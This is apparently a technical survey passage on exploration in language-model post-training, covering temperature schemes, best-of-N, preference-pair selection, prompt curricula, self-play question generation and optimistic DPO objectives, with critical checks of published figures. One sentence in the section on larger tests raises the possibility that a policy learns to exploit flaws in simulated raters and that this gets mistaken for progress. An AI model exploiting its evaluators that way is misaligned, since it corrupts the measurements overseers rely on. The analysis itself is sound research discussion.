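The sum in the formula above is as infeasible to compute as $Z(x)$ was for DPO, so in practice the temperature acts on one token at a time. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of choosing that token becomes

$$P_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising the temperature also makes senseless tokens more likely, which the three-response example doesn't show. Suppose that at each step the model gives 99% to one sensible token and spreads the last 1% evenly over a hundred senseless ones. At a temperature of 1.5, the combined probability of the senseless tokens rises to 18%. A 20-token sentence then has a 2% chance of containing none of them, compared with 82% at a temperature of 1. So a high temperature produces more unusual responses, but most of them are unusual because they contain senseless tokens.

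One common fix is to exclude unlikely tokens. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) collected responses for labelling by sampling each token from only the five most probable. This keeps the text coherent and still gives some variety, but it can never produce a response that needs a lower-ranked token at any point.

Temperature also cannot be used to target a particular idea. Raising it gives two equally unlikely tokens the same boost, even if one begins a different method of proof and the other is a spelling mistake. The boost also doesn't depend on how often earlier rounds have tried a response. For the model that proves nearly everything by induction, a few tokens near the start may determine the method. A temperature high enough to change the method also adds randomness to all the algebra that follows.

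### Letting the temperature vary

The obvious improvement is to raise the temperature only where it might do some good. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) does this for each token, using the *entropy* $H_t$ of the model's next-token probabilities. Entropy is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The temperature at position $t$ is

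$$T_t = T_{\text{base}}\left(1 + c\,\frac{\log H_t - \hat\rho}{\hat\sigma}\right)$$

where $\hat\rho$ is a chosen quantile of log-entropy, $\hat\sigma$ measures its spread, and $c$ sets how far the temperature can move. The method takes both statistics from the previous training step, since it can't know the entropies of a response it has not finished writing. With a base temperature of 1 and $c = 0.2$, a token one unit of spread above the quantile gets a temperature of 1.2, and a token one unit below gets 0.8. The aim is to explore at real forks in the text and keep the rest coherent.

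This works if the model gives substantial probability to more than one option at the fork. But the rare responses that matter here often depend on an option to which the model gives almost no probability. If it opens with induction 99.9% of the time and with contradiction 0.1%, its entropy at that token is very low, even if induction is the wrong approach, so the rule lowers the temperature there. At a temperature of 0.8, contradiction drops from one opening in 1,000 to about one in 5,600.

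The best temperature can also change during training. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) argues against choosing one from a few warm-up steps, because differences early in training are often negligible and the ranking of temperatures can flip later. It instead samples each prompt at several temperatures, dividing the usual number of responses among them. This reduces the risk of relying on a bad temperature, but it does worse than using only the best one. In the three-response example, 100 samples split evenly between temperatures of 1 and 1.5 have a 9% chance of including C, compared with 1% if all are drawn at 1 and 17% if all are drawn at 1.5.

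*Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) looked at how well a fixed temperature fits the responses that training rewards. Each training run fixed the temperature at 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5 and used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For every response, the study computed the temperature at which the model would have been most likely to produce it. That temperature generally differed from the fixed one, and it clustered around different values for above-average responses than for below-average ones.

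So there is room to make good responses more likely, but the analysis included only responses that had already appeared in training. In the three-response example, A's probability is highest at the lowest possible temperature, B's peaks at a temperature of about 8, and C's keeps rising as the temperature increases. A rule tuned on good responses the model has already produced would settle on a temperature that suits B.

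The same worry applies to training the temperature with reinforcement learning. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) treats the temperature as a second policy and trains it jointly with the model on the same task reward, so that it can vary across prompts, token positions and stages of training. The paper reports better reasoning and more stable training than with fixed or scheduled temperatures. But a temperature that would make C easier to find gets no extra reward until C is sampled and scored, so learning the temperature can speed up the search only after it has had some success.

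### How many responses to draw

Drawing more responses per prompt is the other simple remedy, but on a fixed budget it means covering fewer prompts. Gulcehre and colleagues drew 25, 100 or 1,000 candidate translations per sentence, depending partly on how many sentences they had. By their account, the Chinese-to-English dataset was about a hundred times the size of the German-to-English one, and even 25 candidates per sentence produced a batch of 890 million translations. The English-to-Chinese batch held 3 million, which at 1,000 candidates per sentence means about 3,000 source sentences.

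One of their results indicates how much a deeper search can find. They sampled $N$ translations of a sentence from finished models and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. The best ReST model needed fewer than 10 samples to match the reward that the original supervised model reached with 200. The supervised model could therefore already produce translations that scored this well, but only rarely, and training made them common. Some of this improvement may again be in reward scores rather than translation quality.

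Independent samples also repeat each other. If a model favours one way of solving a problem, most of a larger batch will use it. An alternative is to draw a few varied attempts and use the remaining attempts to improve the most promising one. In *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues work out when this helps. Suppose 6 of 16 attempts go to finding different approaches and 10 to refining the best one. If only those 10 count, they must do as well as 16 ordinary samples, so each must be worth at least 1.6 ordinary ones.

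The model also has to find that approach first. If it uses the approach in half of its responses, it needs four or five samples for a 95% chance of producing it at least once. If it uses the approach in only a tenth of them, it needs 28 or 29 samples, which is already more than the whole budget.

Choraria and colleagues tested this on 1,024 very hard mathematics problems, using eight model versions from three families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. For each problem, a model wrote 32 short openings, an automatic rule kept 6 that looked different from one another, and the remaining budget went to refinement. One refinement method restarted failed attempts at the tokens where the model had been least certain. The other had the model criticise a failed attempt and try again. They compared the results with those from 16 independent samples, using pass@16, the share of problems for which at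 least one of 16 attempts is correct.

Both methods mostly matched or improved on independent sampling for models that had been through post-training. For base models, which have not, results were about the same or worse. Choraria and colleagues attribute this difference to diversity. A base model's answers vary a lot, so every independent sample has a fair chance of trying something new, and refinement loses that advantage. The loss is smaller for a post-trained model because its answers vary less. Choraria and colleagues report the same pattern when the methods generate training data, but caution that the dataset, prompts, model size and sampling settings could all affect it.

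This poses a small problem for repeated self-training. Later rounds use a post-trained model, for which refinement is more efficient, but refinement mostly improves approaches the model already takes. A gain from refinement therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped missing rare approaches.

### Two random responses or the extremes

In preference learning, developers also decide which of the sampled responses to compare. The simplest choice is to draw two and label them. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) describe this as standard practice in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, though their version redraws the second response until it differs from the first.

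That refinement would change Xie and colleagues' two-response example, where the learner wastes its labels comparing the common response with itself. With redrawing, the first pair contains the rare response, but at $\beta = 0.01$ it still takes about 268,000 draws on average to get that response. A real model can also write the same mediocre answer in thousands of slightly different wordings, none of which count as duplicates.

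A popular alternative is the best-against-worst pairing mentioned earlier. Xie and colleagues attribute a version with eight responses per prompt to Dong and colleagues' *RLHF Workflow* (2024) and call it a heuristic exploration strategy. If the ranking is right, the better of two random responses beats, on average, 67% of the policy's responses, while the best of eight beats 89% and the worst of eight beats 11%. The chance that the sample includes a response from the policy's top 5% rises from 10% with two responses to 34% with eight.

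Xie and colleagues trained a plain iterative DPO model from the same starting model, prompts and preference model as Dong and colleagues, but from two random responses per prompt. This allows a rough comparison of the two final models:

| Benchmark | Two random responses | Best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 27.3 | 31.7 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 24.9 | 23.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.9 | 78.6 |

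The chat results conflict, and Xie and colleagues warn that rerunning training with a different random seed can move chat win rates by 3 or 4 points. The difference in mathematics is larger. But the eight-response model also used four times as many generated responses, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from pairing extremes and how much from sampling more. Neither recipe helps much with very rare responses, because eight samples include a response of probability 0.0001 less than once in a thousand prompts.

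### Where the second response comes from

Both responses can come from the current policy, or one can come from another source. The theoretical version of Xie and colleagues' algorithm draws one from the current policy and one from the reference model. They say that drawing both from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring properly when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model covers the good responses well.

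Suppose the reference model produces two responses equally often, but after some unlucky labels the policy produces one 99.9% of the time and the other 0.1%. If both samples in each pair come from this policy, only about one pair in 500 contains both responses. The other 499 contain the same response twice, so they provide no information about which is better. If one sample comes from the reference model instead, half the pairs contain both responses, and their labels quickly reveal the error.

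Drawing the second response from a fixed model also helps the proof. A preference label reveals only the difference between two rewards, and with a fixed model, each label measures the first response against the same standard. To trust its estimate for a response, the learner then needs enough data on that response. If the second response comes from a policy that keeps changing, the learner needs enough data on each combination of responses, and there are far more combinations than responses. Xie and colleagues' guarantee holds for any fixed second sampler and for some that change, such as a random choice among all the policies so far.

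Their own experiments, however, drew both responses from the current policy. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared two samplers in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with their method, DEPO, which adds an exploration bonus to DPO, and used a reward model to supply the labels.

| Source of the two responses | Win rate, round 2 | Average reward, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 3 |
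|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, twice | 88.6 | −2.84 | 92.5 | 0.21 |
| Previous policy and reference model | 87.8 | −4.09 | 91.7 | −2.63 |

The win rates are too close to mean much. In the main experiment, the same on-policy sampler had a win rate of 92.8% and an average reward of 0.66, so two reports of the same set-up differ by 0.3 points in win rate and 0.45 in reward. The 2.84 gap in average reward is much larger than that 0.45 difference. The two measures can disagree because win rate counts a narrow win as much as a wide one.

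Zhang and colleagues suggest that the mixed pairs are too easy, and their numbers make this plausible. On general-purpose prompts, the starting model has an average reward of −7.92, and the mixed-pair policy has −4.09 after two rounds. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula on this scale, a typical response from that policy beats a typical one from the starting model about 98% of the time. Such labels mainly confirm that training has helped. They carry little information about which of the policy's *current* responses is best, which is the information training requires by round three.

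The experiment does not refute the theory, though, because the mixed arm changes two things. It takes one response from the reference model, as the theory recommends, but takes the other from the previous policy instead of the current one. Data that is a round old is a serious handicap in a run of three rounds. The mixed arm's reward after round three is close to the on-policy arm's after round two.

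The bonus may matter too. In Zhang and colleagues' training objective, the bonus raises the probability of the second response in each pair. If that response comes from the reference model, the bonus pulls the policy back towards the weak model it started from. Neither paper reports a cleaner test that pairs the current policy with the reference model and leaves out the bonus.

Both sides could also be right. The theoretical protection is against a policy becoming nearly certain of a wrong answer, which happens most easily when $\beta$ is small and training is long. Three rounds of training from a decent starting model may never reach that point. The protection also covers only responses that the reference model produces reasonably often. In Xie and colleagues' example of a rare good response, a sample from the reference model is almost always the common response again.

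### Choosing pairs that the reward model is unsure about

The methods so far choose pairs using either no information or a single score per response. A single score doesn't distinguish a confident estimate that a response is mediocre from a guess. An *epistemic neural network* adds an estimate of this uncertainty. In the versions used for preference learning, it is a group of small networks that take the same language model's internal representation of a response as input but start from different random weights. With training, their scores converge for responses like those in the data but still differ for others.

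A label is more useful when the group's members disagree than when they all predict a close contest. If raters split evenly between two responses and every member predicts that split, the next label is random and the reward model will learn almost nothing from it. If half the members are confident in the first response and half in the second, the average prediction is also an even split, but a label would show which half is wrong.

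Dwaracherla and colleagues tested four ways of choosing pairs. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote the responses, and a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro stood in for human raters. Passive sampling simply compared two different responses. The other three methods chose two out of 100 candidates for each prompt:

- *Boltzmann exploration* favours responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
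- *Infomax* picks the pair on which the group's predictions vary most.
- *Double Thompson sampling* picks one member of the group at random and takes that member's favourite response, then does the same with another random member until it has two different responses. After 30 failed attempts it picks the second one at random.

Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed about a tenth as many labels to match the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000, and its advantage seemed to grow with the amount of data. Infomax started well but fell far behind, possibly because it keeps selecting clearly poor responses as long as there is uncertainty about exactly how poor they are. Double Thompson sampling selects only responses that some member of the group rates highest.

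Uncertainty estimates can help a reward model correct its mistakes. On one prompt, the simulated raters preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration came to favour the less preferred one and still did after 40,000 labels. The one trained with double Thompson sampling was also wrong at times, but its range of uncertainty still included the right answer, and it recovered.

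The method saves labels but requires more generation, with 100 responses per label instead of about two. That is a good trade when people do the labelling and a worse one when a cheap model does. More importantly for self-training, Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only the reward model, not the language model. They measured the reward model's quality by using it to choose the best of 100 new responses from the same Gemini Nano. No selection rule can find a rare response that is not among the 100 candidates.

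*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) raises a different objection, which is that double Thompson sampling comes from problems where the responses tried during learning count towards the final score, so it tries to keep both of them good. Dwaracherla and colleagues judged their methods only by the quality of what the system had learned, so a poor response can be worth labelling if the answer is informative. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* also finds that pure information-seeking is not the best choice. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) propose a method in between, which reduces uncertainty only about the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a bandit model, they prove a bound on regret that grows polynomially in every parameter, which avoids the exponential factors in the guarantees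 for greedy sampling.

### Larger tests

Asghari and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment at a larger scale and this time trained the language model as well. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, 200,000 training prompts and simulated raters based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared four procedures:

| Procedure | When the policy changes | Which pair gets a label |
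|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels | Two samples from the starting model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Two samples from the latest policy |
| Online | After every 64 labels | Two at random out of 16 |
| Information-directed | After every 64 labels | The pair out of 16 that a group of 100 networks disagrees about most |

The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. In the paper's example of how it selects pairs, the model gave sixteen answers when asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

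Choosing pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The offline procedure never uses responses from an improved policy, and the online procedure did much better than it even while picking pairs at random. The online methods also relied on a small constant added to every reinforcement signal. Without it, performance collapsed partway through training unless the team lowered the learning rate. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of choosing pairs, which improved on a method that was already good.

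Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. This projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times more labels than they tested, so the thousandfold figure depends on a guess about how the curve continues. The simulated raters that supplied the labels also judged the final models. If the policy learned to exploit flaws in those raters, its win rate would rise and the exploitation would be mistaken for progress.

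Surprisingly, picking the most uncertain pair worked so well here, though infomax had fallen behind in the earlier study. One possible reason is that the policy was now learning too. As it improves, it stops writing the poor responses on which infomax would otherwise waste labels. The team doesn't report a run with double Thompson sampling, so this is a guess.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares nine selection methods within one system, using a large language model as the judge and standard benchmarks to measure the results. Two of the methods are new, and both are designed to find pairs of responses with a large difference in quality. *DeltaUCB* picks the pair whose difference could be largest, given the uncertainty. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* pairs the best response under one random draw of the rewards with the worst under another.

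To see how the rules differ, suppose the reward model estimates rewards of 2 ± 0.5 for response D, 0 ± 1 for E and 0.5 ± 3 for F.

| Rule | Pair it labels |
|---|---|
| Highest against lowest estimate | D and E |
| Infomax | E and F |
| Double Thompson sampling | Usually D and F |
| DeltaUCB | D and F |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Usually D with either E or F |

Infomax leaves out D, the response most likely to be good, because its reward is already fairly certain. Ranking by estimates alone leaves out F, which might be the best of the three. Melikidze and colleagues found that their two new methods consistently beat the simple heuristics and the older bandit methods. The new methods also matched or exceeded earlier results with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

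A wide gap between two responses seems to help more when it comes from an unusually good response than from an unusually bad one. This probably explains why searching for large gaps can help, even though Zhang and colleagues blamed their mixed sampler's poor results on pairs that were too easy. When one response comes from the reference model, the winner is usually just a typical response from the policy, so training on it teaches the policy to write what it already writes. A method that searches many candidates for a large gap usually finds a winner that is much better than average.

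Melikidze and colleagues also chose from unusually good responses, which came from 30 openly available models in 12 families, with instructions varied at random to make the answers more diverse. Unlike the other methods here, this one can include responses that the model in training would almost never write. But the model is then no longer the only source of its own training data, and the pool is limited to responses that some other model can already write.

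## Choosing the prompts

The prompts determine which parts of the model's behaviour a batch can show. If every prompt asks for arithmetic, the batch will not show how the model answers a medical question, whatever the sampling temperature.

ReST draws the prompts for every Grow step from its original dataset, so its second Grow step produced new translations of the same source sentences. If the dataset contains no legal contracts, no round will include a translation of one, and the policy's handling of contracts will change only as a side effect of training on other text. Gulcehre and colleagues note that developers can sample new inputs where these are easy to get. For example, a language model could write the descriptions for an image generator.

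New prompts can also make a rare behaviour common. The model in the earlier example opens only one proof in 1,000 with contradiction, so on its usual problems it needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of trying it at least once. If a developer asks it to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, it will probably use contradiction on the first sample, because textbooks prove it that way. Training on that proof may make contradiction more likely on other problems, though the size of this effect has to be measured.

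### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

Suppose a verifier scores each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. The variance of the score is then $p(1-p)$. Under GRPO, a group of responses that are all right or all wrong provides no learning signal, because every score equals the group's average.

| Success rate $p$ | Variance $p(1-p)$ | Chance that 8 responses include both right and wrong answers |
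|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 7.7% |

Developers therefore often filter prompts by difficulty. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) samples ten answers to each question and keeps the question if three to seven of them match the most common answer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) keeps a similar middle range, from 0.3 to 0.7. Repeating the filter as the model improves produces a curriculum, a sequence of prompts that gets harder.

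The trouble is that variance treats a success rate of 0.01 like one of 0.99, although the model has far more to learn from the harder prompt. Huang and colleagues justify aiming for 0.5 with a theoretical bound. They measure what the solver could still learn by the KL divergence from its current policy to the optimal one, and state that this is at least $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$, which peaks at $p = 0.5$. If the optimal policy is the one that maximises the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as the reference, we can calculate the divergence exactly:

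$$\log\!\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.5$ this gives 0.120, close to the stated 0.125. But at $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 4.3, well below the stated 12.5, so the bound fails there. The peak also moves. At $\beta = 0.1$ the divergence is 5.3 for $p = 0.01$, 6.7 for $p = 0.1$ and only 0.09 for $p = 0.99$. So when the penalty is weak, the model has the most left to learn from hard prompts.

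Filtering can still be reasonable. A prompt with a 1% success rate needs about 300 responses for a 95% chance of one success, and developers may get more from using those responses on easier prompts. But filtering also limits exploration. A filter that requires three to seven correct answers out of ten removes almost all the prompts on which good responses are rare. A prompt with a 1% success rate passes it about once in 9,000 tries.

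### Selecting and rewriting prompts

When labels are expensive, developers can choose which prompts to label. Suppose a reward model is uncertain only about tax questions, which make up 1% of the prompts. If developers choose prompts at random, 10,000 labels will include about 100 on tax. Active prompt selection assigns more labels to prompts where the reward model is uncertain. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical analysis by Das and colleagues in which choosing prompts uniformly can keep the learner from reaching the best policy. Zhang and colleagues credit Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) with a provably efficient method for choosing which prompts to query.

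Ye and colleagues' method, eva, adds new prompts as well as selecting from existing ones. It samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model and uses the gap between the highest and lowest scores to measure how informative the prompt is. It then draws prompts with probability proportional to this gap and has a language model rewrite them to be more demanding or to cover related topics. The policy trains on responses to the rewritten prompts.

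Ye and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using 10,000 prompts per round by default. After one round of DPO, they compared several sources of prompts for a second:

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| Selected from the original prompts | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Rewritten, without selection | 57.5 | 53.4 |
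| Selected by score gap, then rewritten | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| New prompts, mostly written by people | 59.8 | 55.7 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 deliberately difficult requests, new prompts helped more than reusing old ones, although the selection-only run also had fewer distinct prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the second round made little difference. The most likely explanation for this difference is that new prompts helped on tests that resemble them, since eva's rewriting shifted the training prompts towards mathematics and programming over the rounds. Longer training on the original prompts did not reproduce eva's gains.

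Choosing prompts by the variance of their scores did worse than rewriting without selection, at 54.8 on Arena-Hard. This is surprising given the argument for variance above, but the gap gives more weight than variance does to prompts on which the model occasionally does much better than usual. If one response out of eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, the gap is 1, the same as for an even split, while the variance is 0.11 instead of 0.25.

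The gap can only reflect responses that the model samples. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, eight samples are all A 43% of the time. The gap is then zero and eva never selects the prompt, although C has twice A's reward.

### Questions the model writes for itself

Self-play methods work without a list of prompts. R-Zero starts from two copies of one model, a proposer that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. In each round, the proposer trains against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 candidate questions. The solver then trains on the questions that pass the difficulty filter. No person or program supplies correct answers, so the solver receives a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the most common of its ten earlier answers to that question.

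The proposer's reward for a question $x$ is

$$r(x) = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - 2\left|\hat p(x) - \tfrac12\right| - \lambda\,\frac{|C|}{B}\right)$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, $B$ is the number of questions in the batch, $|C|$ is the number in the same cluster of similarly worded questions, and $\lambda$, set to 1, is the weight of the repetition penalty. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if half the answers agree and 0.2 if nine out of ten do. If its cluster fills a quarter of the batch, it loses 0.25.

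*R-Zero*'s project page gives the average mathematics scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Training | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.6 |
| Questions from an untrained proposer | 44.4 |
| R-Zero, round 1 | 48.1 |
| R-Zero, round 2 | 48.4 |
| R-Zero, round 3 | 49.1 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and Huang and colleagues found that a fourth round lowered the score to 46.5. The questions did get harder, as the first-round solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third round's.

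As *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) stresses, $\hat p$ measures agreement, not correctness. This is a serious limitation for exploration. Suppose the solver gives the right answer 5% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and another wrong answer 45% of the time. The proposer earns nearly the full reward for this question, and the solver then trains towards the more common wrong answer. This makes the right answer rarer, even when the solver has found it. Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

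A solver may also give different answers to the same question because the question is ambiguous. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward but guides the proposer with a diagnosis of what the solver needs to practise.

### How the questions become narrower

The proposer is itself a policy that trains on its own samples, so it has the same exploration problem as the solver. If it samples awkward probability questions and they earn a high reward, it will write more of them and may never try geometry. Yu and colleagues call this diversity collapse, in which the model's questions converge on familiar types because its underlying knowledge doesn't change.

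When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's repetition penalty and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, the mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 45.8 and the general reasoning average from 31.2 to 28.7. This is fairly direct evidence that varied questions help, because the solver still gave the same number of answers to each question. However, the difficulty filter may have kept different numbers of questions in the two runs, which could explain part of the drop.

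The penalty is also a crude measure of variety. It compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so two questions that need the same method but have different stories can count as different, and the proposer isn't penalized for repeating a question from an earlier batch. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* raises the penalty's weight to 10, so a question gets no reward if a tenth of the pool has similar wording, but the penalty still doesn't detect repeated methods.

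Yu and colleagues instead show the proposer a few human examples. Their method, R-Few, takes 1% or 5% of a dataset of 232,000 questions and puts zero to five of them in each proposer prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score over nine benchmarks was 53.7 for R-Zero, 55.1 for R-Few with 1% of the data and 56.7 with 5%. The solver also trained on the human questions, so some of the improvement may come from their reliable answers.

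### Questions from outside documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer gets a different document for each question, writes the question, and takes the answer from the document. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to write a question about an alien planet's eclipses that required several steps of geometry.

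The documents vary the questions without relying on the proposer to come up with new subjects. They also add facts that the model may not know and provide answers that don't depend on a majority vote. On a 4-billion-parameter model, training reached an average of 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. Documents change both the questions and the reliability of the answers, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from more varied questions.

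In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used documents in every run but varied the documents' subject. They kept the training settings the same throughout, with 640 steps, batches of 128 and eight answers per question.

| Source of documents | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning texts | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Mathematics texts | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

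Each source helped most on its own subject, and the mixture did well on both without being best at either. Liu and colleagues report the mixture as the best overall, with 44.9 against 43.2 for mathematics texts alone. But weighting all eleven benchmarks equally reproduces their overall scores for the other two runs and gives 44.8 for mathematics texts alone, so the mixture's overall advantage may be an arithmetic error. The experiment shows that the subject of the prompts affects what the model learns, but it is weak evidence that greater diversity raises the overall score. A cleaner test would draw all prompts from one source and vary the number of prompts while keeping the total number of responses fixed.

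Liu and colleagues also compared ways of rewarding the proposer. SPICE's reward depends on the variance of the solver's scores and peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Absolute Zero, an earlier self-play method for programming tasks, rewards the proposer with the solver's failure rate, $1-p$, if the solver succeeds at least once, so it favours the hardest questions that still produce a success. When the solver gets one answer out of eight right, the proposer earns 0.88 under Absolute Zero's rule and 0.37 under SPICE's.

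| Proposer's reward | Mathematics average | General reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| R-Zero | 50.0 | 33.9 |
| SPICE | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Favouring very hard questions did worst, even though a model can have the most left to learn from them. With only eight answers per question, a single correct answer may be a lucky guess, and a very hard question usually gets no correct answers. Hard questions probably need more answers each, but none of these rewards changes how many are sampled.

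Guessing is a problem for SPICE's reward too, because many of the questions offer four choices. If the solver doesn't know the answer but two of its eight guesses are right, the proposer earns 0.82, so a question about an obscure fact can score almost as well as an ideal one.

Newer systems draw on wider sources. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver with an external search environment and no human-written questions. *WIST* takes its material from the open web and uses a tree of topics to decide where to look next. It typically outperforms self-play that uses no outside material or only a fixed collection of documents. In *Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments*, the proposer writes executable environments for the solver to work in. All three widen the range of tasks, but the solver still has to find good responses by sampling from its own policy.

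### A theoretical measure of diversity

Zhang and colleagues connect diversity to regret in their analysis of DEPO, their exploration-bonus method. They describe each response by a list of $d$ numerical features and each comparison by the difference $\psi$ between the two responses' lists. They call a task $\gamma$-diverse if, in every round,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi\psi^\top \mid \text{history}\big] \succeq \gamma I$$

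where $I$ is the identity matrix. In other words, for any direction in the feature space, the average squared size of $\psi$ along that direction is at least $\gamma$. Suppose one direction corresponds to tact. If every prompt asks for arithmetic, the two responses may never differ in tact, and $\gamma$ is then zero.

For $T$ rounds, Zhang and colleagues prove that the exploration part of the regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ on a $\gamma$-diverse task, plus a term that does not grow with $T$ except through logarithms. Without the condition, their bound is proportional to $d\sqrt{T}$. Both bounds leave out logarithmic factors and share a factor that depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing both by $\sqrt{dT}$ shows when diversity improves the bound:

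$$\sqrt{\frac{dT}{\gamma}} < d\sqrt{T} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \gamma > \frac{1}{d}$$

But this can't happen under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions. They require $\psi$ to have length at most 1, so its squared sizes along $d$ perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and the smallest average squared size is at most $1/d$. The two bounds are therefore at best equal, even when coverage is perfectly uniform. With four features, the largest possible $\gamma$ is 0.25, which makes both bounds proportional to $4\sqrt{T}$. If coverage is uneven and $\gamma$ is 0.01, the bound that was meant to be better is proportional to $20\sqrt{T}$.

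The additional term is proportional to $\sqrt{d}/\gamma^2$, which is at least $d^{2.5}$. Zhang and colleagues' experiments use 512 features, so $d^{2.5}$ is about 5.9 million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this term alone exceeds the ordinary bound until training has run for about 134 million rounds.

The condition is also hard to maintain. Zhang and colleagues consider it plausible when prompts are diverse, but it has to hold for every policy that training can reach. As a policy settles on one kind of answer, its two responses to any prompt become more alike, and $\gamma$ can fall even when the prompts are varied. The theorem defines coverage precisely but does not prove that diverse prompts reduce regret. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't test this either, because they compare algorithms without varying prompt diversity.

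## Adding optimism to preference training

Better samplers and prompts change a model's training data but not its training objective. In May 2024, three groups independently proposed changing the objective, within a week of each other. Each added a term to the DPO loss that pushes the model away from familiar responses, and justified the term as a form of optimism.

### The optimism principle

Optimism means acting as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow. Suppose a learner has two options with rewards between 0 and 1. It has tried option A 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B four times, with an average of 0.5. If B's true average is 0.8, a learner that picks the option with the higher observed average will keep choosing A and never correct its estimate of B.

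An optimistic learner adds a margin for error to each option's average and picks the option with the higher total, its *upper confidence bound*. With a margin of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ trials, A gets 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and B gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the learner tries B. If B's true average is 0.8, its total stays above 0.7 and the learner has found the better option. If B's true average is 0.5, its total falls to 0.7 after 21 more trials and the learner goes back to A. Those trials earn about 2 units less reward than A would have, but the learner now knows that B is worse.

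This recipe needs a trial count for every option. Almost every response a language model could write has a count of zero, and reliable error margins on a large neural network's estimates are very hard to get. Dwaracherla and colleagues approximated the margins with a group of networks whose estimates diverge where data is scarce. The three methods from May 2024 use neither counts nor groups of networks.

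### Favouring reward functions that promise more

Preference data usually fits many reward functions. If every pair so far compares one familiar response with another, a reward function that gives some untried response 0.2 may fit exactly as well as one that gives it 1. An optimistic learner picks the second, because if that function is right, a policy can score higher. In symbols, the learner chooses

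$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big\{\ell(r) - \alpha\, J^*(r)\big\}, \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi\big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big\}$$

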